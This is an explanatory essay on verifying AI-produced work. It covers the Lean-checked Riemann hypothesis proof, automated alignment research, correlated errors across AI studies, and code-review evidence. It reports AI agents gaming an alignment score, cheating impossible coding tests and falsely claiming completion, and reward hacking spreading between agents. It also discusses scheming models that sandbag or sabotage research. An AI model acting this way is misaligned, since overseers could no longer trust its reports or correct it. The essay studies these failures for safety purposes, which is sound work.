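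Under the Linux rules, maintainers could have refused this without reading it. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to the Chinese news site ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Alpöge also could not have defended every part. He said Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, nevertheless certified the proof a day later. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

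They needed to establish four things. First, the statement had to be right, and Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. Second, dozens of people compiled the code, which showed that it was complete and produced the same proof on different machines. Third, to confirm that the code proved the right theorem, the community wrote a separate file with only the official statement and a placeholder for the proof. Two independent tools compared this file with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. One of them, Comparator, also takes a list of permitted axioms, according to its page in Lean's package index, so an author cannot add an extra assumption unnoticed. Fourth, several programs checked the proof itself, using an exported copy with no program code in case Alpöge's files contained something malicious.

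Checking the proof required substantial but manageable hardware. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the exported proof filled about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, needed just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one type of definition in the proof, so Sutherland built a newer version. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

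People had to read much less. The statement takes up one line in Lean, apart from the definition of the zeta function. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described both more than a year before the proof appeared. People with no stake in Alpöge's proof had therefore settled what would count as success before he claimed it. If Claude had written the statement along with the proof, the community would first have had to ask whether the two had been fitted to each other.

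The proof could also be split after its release. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. Its makers cut the proof at one difficult estimate about prime numbers and had a checker confirm that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the estimate holds. A mathematician can now study the estimate and the deduction from it separately. Kernel maintainers won't consider work until its author has divided it this way, but here other people began dividing the proof within hours of its release, and nobody had to wait for the divisions to know that the theorem was true.

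### What the shorter version added

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two rewritten versions of the proof. The compact one has about 76,000 lines and the more readable one about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact version through six checkers, and all six accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The compact version's theorems are identical to the original ones.

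The rewriting added almost nothing to the certainty that the hypothesis is true, because several checkers had already accepted the first proof, and a mistake in the formal statement would have affected both versions equally. But it made the result much easier to check. ITHome reported that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server, while the compact version takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Many more people can therefore check it themselves.

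The readable version also includes documentation and a guide to the files, which give mathematicians a better place to start. Nobody had read it through when it came out, and a correct proof may still lack an explanation that people can understand.

A volunteer project had already removed all the code that the final theorems never used, but this cut the length by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that crossed the old file boundaries, and repackaged the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Changes this deep would ordinarily require a new review from the beginning, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that researchers can automatically check that a simplification has not damaged a proof. Claude could therefore rewrite everything without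 anyone having to trust the rewriting.

This reverses the order in the Linux kernel, where authors tidy a change before maintainers accept it. Maintainers have good reason to insist on that order, because they must repair the code for years and other developers will build on it. The Lean community took on no such duty when it certified Alpöge's theorem, but it would if it added 17 million lines to Mathlib. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI in mathematics but warn that a rushed effort to formalize everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. A safety team could likewise believe a result because a machine has checked it, and still refuse to build its own tools on code that nobody understands.

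### Proofs about software

A safety team is more likely to need proofs about programs than about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft developed Lean to verify that software would work as intended, and mathematicians adopted it soon afterwards.

A proof about a program covers only the property that someone chose to state. Suppose a research agent submits a software library with a proof that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, the proof would be much stronger than testing, which can usually only sample the possible inputs. But it would not cover longer inputs, multiple threads or other programs that use the library, and it would not show that the library gives correct answers. A maintainer could stop looking for memory errors in the cases the proof covers, but would have to review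 everything else as before.

A machine can check some safety work, such as a proof that the software confining a model never opens a network connection. Whether the model itself is scheming is much harder to put into a theorem, because someone would have to define, in terms of the billions of numbers that make up the model, what it means to have an objective and to hide it. Researchers have no agreed definition, so a proof checker has nothing to check. They could state something narrower, such as that the model never produces certain forbidden phrases in reply to short inputs, but a scheming model could easily satisfy that condition.

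The main objection to the second position is that much of the difficulty with scheming lies in stating the question. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favorable case, because mathematicians had agreed on the question for more than 160 years and lacked only the answer. Supporters of machine checking can reply that alignment research does not have to prove its conclusions, since most sciences rely on experiments.

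### Carlsmith's order of automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as a model's score on a test. Other work resembles normal science, in which people ask whether the data fit a hypothesis or whether the mathematics is correct. People can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking about whether it is right. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in this kind of work.

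He argues that much alignment research is normal science and that AI systems can take it over first, because people are fairly good at evaluating it. Large numbers of automated researchers could then run experiments on evaluation methods. They could test whether AI assistance helps people judge difficult work, study how a model trained on checkable tasks behaves on less checkable ones, and improve tools for looking inside models and detecting scheming. With better evaluation methods, people could then hand over conceptual research more safely.

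The order is sensible because it delays the least checkable work until better checks exist. But researchers have to test new evaluation methods on questions whose answers they know, and the argument assumes that the methods will work as well on conceptual questions, whose answers they don't know. Experiments can only partly test this assumption. Carlsmith himself doubts how far AI assistance can stretch human judgment, and thinks it would be hard to help average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. Some alignment questions may be even harder to evaluate, if they are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

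Scheming weakens the argument further. A scheming agent could save its dishonesty for tasks that people cannot check. It could also hold back good research that it is able to do, and no check of the submitted work would reveal this. Carlsmith calls relying on research from scheming systems "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong ways of evaluating the work itself. A team that follows his plan therefore needs evidence about scheming before the stage where the plan was supposed to supply better evidence.

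### Agents that optimized an alignment score

Anthropic has already tried the easiest kind of automation that Carlsmith describes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small enough for researchers to know what the strong one could do when properly trained.

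They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let w be the weak teacher's score on a task, c the strong model's score at its full capability, and s its score after learning from the weak teacher. Then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model can reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it has reached its full capability.

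Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. After five more days, the agents had reached 0.97. In the example above, the humans would have brought the strong model to 64.6% and the agents to 79.4%. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Each had its own workspace, a vague suggestion of where to start, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its attempts. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

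The agents had more time than the people, since two researchers working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. For a team deciding what to accept, however, the server matters more than the comparison with humans, because it could score every attempt without anyone reading the code. The agents could therefore try far more ideas than a person could review. Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

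The agents also found ways to game the measurement, according to a summary in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). PGR depends on how many answers the strong model gets right, but the research question is whether it learned to do so from a weak teacher. An agent that found the correct answers without using the teacher could raise the score without solving the research problem. A person would have to read the method to notice, because a high score looks the same in both cases.

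Honest results may not carry over either. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The PGR of 0.97 was a correct measurement of small models on one chat dataset, but it was a misleading guide to how useful the method would be elsewhere. A proof about all inputs up to a certain size at least makes its limits explicit. A score comes from a sample, so researchers need further experiments to find out how far it applies. In August 2026 Anthropic also tested agents' work on a larger model and with a separate behavioral audit.

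Scoring many methods and picking the best also tends to overstate the winner's performance, even if every agent is honest. Suppose that 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.50 and that each measurement is typically off by 0.05. The best of the 100 will score about 0.62 by luck alone. Proof checking does not have this problem, because failed attempts do not make an accepted proof less valid. A team that accepts work based on a measurement should therefore score the winning method again on data the agents have never seen, and record how many methods were tried.

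With those precautions, a team could extend the approach to scheming. It might train 50 models, give half of them a hidden objective, and ask research agents for a program that tells the two groups apart. The team could count the correct answers without understanding the program. If the program classified all 50 correctly, that would be good evidence that it detects the kind of objective the team planted. It might still miss objectives that models acquired in ordinary training, and the team could not measure how often, because it would not know which models had one.

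## The case that correct pieces can add up to a wrong conclusion

Suppose reviewers have checked ten studies of a new model and found each one sound, and none of the studies found any sign of scheming. Somebody still has to decide how likely it is that the model is scheming, which no review of a single study answers. The third position on AI-produced work is that this last step can go wrong even when everything before it is right. Couder gives a smaller example of the problem from kernel development, in which two branches each work but the kernel that combines them fails. That failure shows up when somebody runs the kernel, but a wrong conclusion about scheming may look exactly like a right one.

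*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the fullest case for this position. The paper contains no new experiments, so it depends on its reasoning and on evidence that others have gathered.

### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan much like Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. Agent 0 does alignment research on Agent 1. Once the developer deploys Agent 1, it helps study Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which uses all the research to estimate how likely the next agent is to be free of scheming. This may be a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), a risk report or just one person's judgment.

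The developer hopes the assessment will show a low risk, but the assessment also has to be calibrated. If a developer gives each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, and those estimates are calibrated, about one of the systems should be scheming. An estimate of 1% that should have been 10% is worse than an accurate estimate of 10%, because the developer will act on it. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it. A mistake in one round can therefore carry over into later ones.

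The paper argues that research agents with no hidden objective could still produce an assessment that is confident and badly wrong, so a team could not avoid the problem by proving that its agents were honest. The paper sets aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 might be scheming and sabotage the work, or the research might find no way to align the next agent, in which case the developer would at least know.

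### Tasks on which human approval is a poor guide

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do when working out what a paper implies. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down a rule for it.

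The problem arises in hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judges tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them does not cancel the errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that light waves were thought to travel through. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

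Research that makes models more capable has fewer of these tasks, because a developer can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know what a model would do if it could cause serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position. They have to measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or signals inside the model, and judge how much these reveal. Even work that looks well defined involves similar judgments. An agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, what situations to set up and what to count as a finding.

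These judgments can fail within a single study or when someone combines several. An agent might conclude that a model is honest from a test that measures politeness. Or every study might be correct, including its stated uncertainty, but the team combines them wrongly. Better review of each study would reduce the first kind of failure but not the second. A rule like the kernel's, which applies to one piece at a time, has the same limit.

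Science has usually recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed it. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on later experiments, because an overoptimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic.

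That argument is strongest for a system that could do catastrophic harm at its first opportunity. According to the paper, misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive, and researchers can learn from those failures. But somebody has to judge whether the lessons apply to a more capable model, which is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. A team also can't count on a small accident to warn it of a large one, because a scheming system has a reason to avoid small accidents.

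### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make all these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find.

The most general is optimization pressure. Training on human feedback rewards an agent for research that looks right to people, which tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. An agent could therefore make fewer errors than a human researcher and still be harder to review, because a larger share of its errors would get through. The paper cites developers' own figures on how models behave when they cannot succeed honestly. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will produce the appearance of success, but not that the appearance is hard to see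 through. According to the paper, people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

Agents may also make alien mistakes, which a human researcher would not make and reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name and learn the test's purpose. This is easy to fix once noticed, but reviewers do not usually check file names for such hints.

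Two more reasons concern the body of research as a whole. Agents that share weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training data are likely to make related mistakes, so their studies are more correlated than those of separate human researchers. Agents also produce far more studies, which creates more places for hidden connections and pressures reviewers to read quickly.

The last reason is that a solution for very advanced systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all. Something like this has already happened in mathematics. Alpöge said that parts of the Riemann hypothesis proof he found with Claude went beyond his command of the subject. He had a proof checker to verify the proof, but nobody has one for an overall safety assessment.

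### Ten studies and one assumption

To illustrate the problem of combining evidence, the paper describes ten research papers that all indicate that the next agent is not scheming. The risk is low if the papers are independent, but much higher if they all assume the same theory of how agents behave, which may be wrong. The paper gives no figures, but a worked example shows how large the difference can be.

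Suppose each of ten studies looks for signs of scheming in an AI system and finds none. Suppose also that the probability of finding none is 0.9 if the system is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. Each result is then three times as likely if the system is not scheming. If the studies are independent, these ratios can be multiplied, so the ten results together favor "not scheming" by 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. A team that started from even odds would put the chance of scheming at about 0.0017%.

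Now suppose all ten studies read the model's internal signals, and all assume that scheming would leave a trace there. The team thinks this assumption is 90% likely to be true. If it is false, the method cannot detect scheming, and each study has a 0.9 probability of a clean result whatever the system is doing. The probability of ten clean results is then

not scheming: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

scheming: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0349

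The ratio has fallen to about 10 to 1, and the chance of scheming, again starting from even odds, is about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the earlier figure, even though every result is the same and no study contains a mistake.

Almost all of the 0.0349 comes from its second term, which covers the case where the assumption is false. If the system is scheming and ten studies have missed it, one false assumption is a much more likely explanation than each study missing it separately by chance.

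The same calculation works for any number of studies. Let q be the probability that the assumption is false and n the number of clean results. Dividing both probabilities by 0.9^n gives

ratio = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/3^n).

More studies shrink the term (1 − q)/3^n toward zero but don't change q, so the ratio can never exceed 1/q. If the assumption has a 10% chance of failing, the limit is 10 to 1, and the team's first few studies reach most of that limit.

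| Clean results | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

The limit is exact only if the studies are useless when the assumption fails. If they were still slightly able to detect scheming, a very large number of them would push the ratio above the limit.

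A team in this position gains almost nothing from an eleventh study that uses the same method. One study of the same strength that did not depend on the assumption would triple the ratio to 30 to 1 and cut the estimated chance of scheming to about 3%. Sharing the assumption lowers the ratio more than doubt about it does. If each of the ten studies rested on a separate assumption with its own 10% chance of being false, the ratio would still be about 9,500 to 1.

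Philosophers of risk have made the same point about other fields. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, the true figure is just over one in a million. More precise calculation within the same argument cannot bring the figure below one in a million, because the argument itself may still be flawed. A second, independent argument can, because both would have to be flawed at once.

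Agreement between results can even reduce confidence in a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is right 70% of the time, but 1% of pots contain a contaminant that makes it point to Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot came from. The first five positive results make a British origin more likely. Each further positive then lowers the probability back toward 50%, because such a long run suggests contamination.

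The ten studies would show the same pattern if the failed method gave clean results 99% of the time instead of 90%. The ratio would peak at about 6.6 to 1 after four studies and fall to 4.5 to 1 after ten. In that case, a team should find a perfect record less reassuring than a slightly imperfect one.

### How far AI systems share their mistakes

The example assumes a shared weakness, and several groups have measured how often AI systems have one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance.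 But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, averaged 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, the researchers used a standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

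effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the three leading models it gives about 1.4. The researchers also made ten judges out of five smaller models by prompting each model in two ways. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, a ceiling much like the one in the worked example. At a correlation of 0.56, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

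Unanimity among AI judges is also weak evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

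These experiments used short questions with known answers. A research study involves hundreds of choices, which gives agents more room to differ, and there is some evidence that they do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which many human analysts worked independently on the same research task. The agents reached different results, mostly through choices that human researchers also make. The results moved closer together after AI reviewers commented on the work, but apparently because agents imitated exemplary papers, not because anyone had worked out which analysis was better. A team that saw the agents agree after review could easily take the agreement as evidence that the result was correct.

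Reviewers may be unable to tell from a set of reports whether they are independent. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model read invented company documents and report estimates of revenue. A program then combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The range did so 94% of the time with one report per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same document and treated as independent. The overconfidence disappeared when each of 16 reports had its own source.

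Bara also tested a program that tried to count the sources behind four reports by comparing their wording. Changing only the wording shifted its count by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four shifted it by 0.04. The documents were artificial and the wording deliberately misleading, so other programs might do better on ordinary reports. Still, a team should require a record of where each study's data and methods came from, since it may not be able to work this out afterward.

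### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up the same fault by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

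Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

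In one experiment, reviewing each submission did not stop cheating from spreading among agents. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, and 82% did if it had been accepted.

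Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently from the other models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all involved programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted.

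These cheats were errors within individual submissions, and a good hidden test would have exposed them. They matter for combining evidence because agents that would otherwise have made different mistakes, or none, made the same one. Ten agents that read each other's drafts could produce ten studies with a flaw that only one of them started with. A team could keep its agents apart, but it would lose the benefit of shared discoveries. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, for instance, had a forum for exchanging findings.

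### Human research shares assumptions too

One reply is that all of this applies to human research too. Human scientists read the same textbooks and use the same methods, so a team that trusted only independent evidence would have to throw out much of science.

The comparison is fair, but the available figures suggest a difference of degree. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of question, about twice the figure for the nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while earlier research had found roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Across five topics, the models' errors also resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that the models learned some of them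 from people. Five topics are too few to establish this, but if it is right, human reviewers may be poor at catching those errors because they share them.

The reply also does not make the risk any smaller. If human research rests on shared assumptions, an overall safety assessment based on it may be overconfident too. AI agents could add to the problem by producing a hundred studies that rest on one assumption before anyone thinks to question it.

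A cautious team might give every AI-produced study less weight. In the worked example, it could treat each clean result as favoring "not scheming" by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten studies would then give a combined ratio of about 58 to 1, still nearly six times too high, and a hundred would give more than 10^17 to 1. With this discount the team would become overconfident more slowly, but preventing overconfidence requires a limit on the combined weight of the whole group. The discount would also undervalue any study that was independent.

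### Easier parts and belief networks

Bowkis and colleagues offer another reply in the paper itself, which is that splitting a hard judgment into parts still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. For example, deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a model is scheming is a fuzzy task, but it may be easier than deciding whether the model is scheming, which is very hard. They consider it an open question how often the parts of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

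Even if they always were, someone would still have to combine the verdicts. Debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, avoids much of this difficulty when the parts form a chain of deductions. But an overall safety assessment combines probabilities. In the worked example, each of the ten reviewers could judge their own study perfectly, and the team could still not know that the right answer was 9%.

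Splitting can help with this too, if each piece must name the pieces it depends on, as the kernel requires of patches. If ten studies each listed "scheming leaves a trace in the model's internal signals" as an assumption, anyone who compared the lists would see that they all depend on it. But authors can list only the assumptions they know they are making, and the 19th-century physicists would probably not have listed the aether as a doubtful one.

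Once a team knows about a dependency, the team can represent it in a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain statement, arrows show which statements affect the probability of others, and a table at each point gives the probabilities. The worked example is a small network like this, with arrows from two statements, "the system is scheming" and "the assumption holds", to each of the ten results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such networks may help, and cite *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a stricter way of building safety cases.

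Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious about the numbers. They say belief networks can handle pieces of evidence that are not independent of one another, but they do not advocate putting numerical probabilities on them. They recommend "what if" experiments, which involve trying a range of values to see what changes. In the worked example, a 1% chance that the assumption fails gives about a 1% chance of scheming, and a 20% chance gives 17%. The result depends almost entirely on the chance that the assumption fails, which none of the ten studies measured, so the team at least learns from the experiment that it should investigate the assumption next.

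Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. Treating the parts as independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and they doubted that anyone could justify such high figures. Assuming independence errs on the side of caution in that structure, because seven parts at 95% each give only 70% if they are independent, but up to 95% if they all hold or all fail together. For ten studies that all support the same conclusion, the same assumption errs toward overconfidence. A team therefore has to know how its evidence fits together before it can tell whether assuming independence will make it too cautious or too confident.

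A network also cannot show a dependency that nobody has drawn, and comparing studies in pairs may not reveal it. If two coins are tossed and a third is placed heads up only when the first two match, any two of the coins are independent, yet the first two determine the third. According to Bowkis and colleagues, groups of studies can depend on each other in similar ways, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it could not would fail at once, but a network drawn earlier would still show those studies as separate evidence.

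## Do smaller pieces get better review?

The objection that correct pieces can support a wrong conclusion assumes that reviewers judge each piece correctly. Kernel maintainers ask for small patches partly because they expect to review them better, but the evidence in their guides is experience. Researchers have since tested parts of this expectation on other software projects.

Splitting a change could help reviewers find more of its faults and reduce the total time they spend on it. A project can get one benefit without the other, and the evidence for both is weaker than the usual advice implies.

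### Experiments on splitting a change

A change is tangled if it mixes edits with different purposes, such as a bug fix and a new feature. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students reviewed a tangled change to a small arcade game. The change was about 100 lines across seven files. It gave one enemy new behavior and moved some code that all the enemies used into a shared place. The researchers planted three defects in it. Half the participants received the change as one pull request, and the other half received the two parts separately.

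Each group had 14 people looking for three defects, or 42 chances to find one. The group that reviewed the change as a single pull request found 20, and the group that reviewed it as two found 17. A gap at least that large would appear about 60% of the time if splitting had no effect (p = 0.6), so chance could easily explain it. Reviews took about the same time on average, 853 seconds for the single pull request and 802 for the pair. The two groups understood the purpose of the change equally well.

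Splitting did seem to reduce false alarms. Reviewers of the tangled version reported six defects that did not exist, and reviewers of the split version reported one (p = 0.03). Screen recordings showed that people with the split version opened related files more often before judging the code, which may explain the result. But the result is based on only seven false alarms, and the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

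Both groups also missed more than half of the planted defects. People who received the change in two neat parts missed 25 of their 42 chances to find a defect, and only one of the 28 participants found the third defect. A team that requires small, self-contained pieces should therefore not assume an approved piece is free of defects.

The experiment tested untangling more than size, because 100 lines is already short. Splitting might matter more for a change of several thousand lines, or for a maintainer who reviews many changes in a day. Di Biase and colleagues also describe experiments with results more favorable to splitting. Tao and Kim found in 2015 that students did review tasks better with untangled changes and took about as long. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found in 2019 that people reviewed small changes significantly better than longer and more complex ones, although the difference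 in complexity alone could explain that result.

### Older advice on size

Companies were recommending small changes before there was much evidence for any particular limit. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) collects some of the advice. Google advised that 100 lines was reasonable and 1,000 too large. A developer in a study based on ten interviews put the limit for a reviewable change at 250 lines. The median change was already far below these limits at Google (24 lines) and in the Linux kernel (32 lines), but it was 263 lines at the telecommunications company Lucent.

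One industrial study, by Bosu and colleagues at Microsoft in 2015, did look at review quality. They found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026). This supports the advice, but a comment can be useful without catching a fault, and changes that touch many files may be harder to review for other reasons.

Kudrjavets and colleagues tested a different benefit, speed. They gathered 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects and compared the number of changed lines with the time from submission to merge. The rank correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the larger of two changes always takes longer. Size therefore accounted for only about 7% of the variation in rank (0.26 squared). The relation was similarly weak in 401,790 reviews from projects that used other review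 systems. They concluded that authors cannot expect to get their work merged sooner by making it smaller.

Time to merge includes days when nobody looks at a change, so it could hide a real difference in reading time. An earlier study of the Linux kernel, which the researchers cite, found that patch size was related to how long reviewers took but not to the time until integration. Neither measure shows how many faults reviewers missed.

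If a short piece waits almost as long as a long one, as the weak relation suggests, splitting work into pieces that must be merged one after another lengthens the total wait. Half of the pull requests in the study were merged within 18 hours. If each took 18 hours, ten dependent pull requests would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. Kernel authors avoid most of this delay because they can send up to about 15 dependent patches together.

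### Size and acceptance of AI-written changes

AI agents now write enough pull requests for researchers to study whether maintainers accept smaller ones more often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of the AI-written pull requests it examined, and that size was one of the common reasons for rejecting the others.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged 71% of them, and the unmerged ones tended to be larger. The paper compares every unmerged pull request with every merged one using Cliff's delta, the share of pairs in which the unmerged one is larger minus the share in which the merged one is. The delta for changed lines was 0.17, which means the unmerged pull request was larger in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if size made no difference.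 The delta was only 0.10 for the number of files, but 0.24 for failed automated checks. Farrag reports that a separate analysis by Destefanis and colleagues found larger changes less likely to be merged for every agent it covered.

These correlations cannot show that splitting a change would get it accepted, because easy changes also tend to be small. In the data of Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to improve performance. Splitting a difficult performance improvement into ten short patches would not make any of them as easy to judge as a short, harmless correction to a sentence in a manual.

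Merge rates also differed between agents. Projects merged 83% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those by GitHub's Copilot. If people gave Codex smaller jobs, projects would merge smaller pull requests more often even if no maintainer cared about size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, although the difference in size was negligible. The paper suggests that developers may be choosing tasks that suit agents.

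Many of the researchers use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), they still report opposite results on size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include and where they set their thresholds.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of review quality. Maintainers might accept short patches more often because the patches are better, or because they check short patches less carefully. Of 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 228 had received no meaningful response from a person and 142 duplicated other work. Splitting the pull requests into smaller ones would not have fixed the duplication, and it would have given maintainers more pull requests to respond to.

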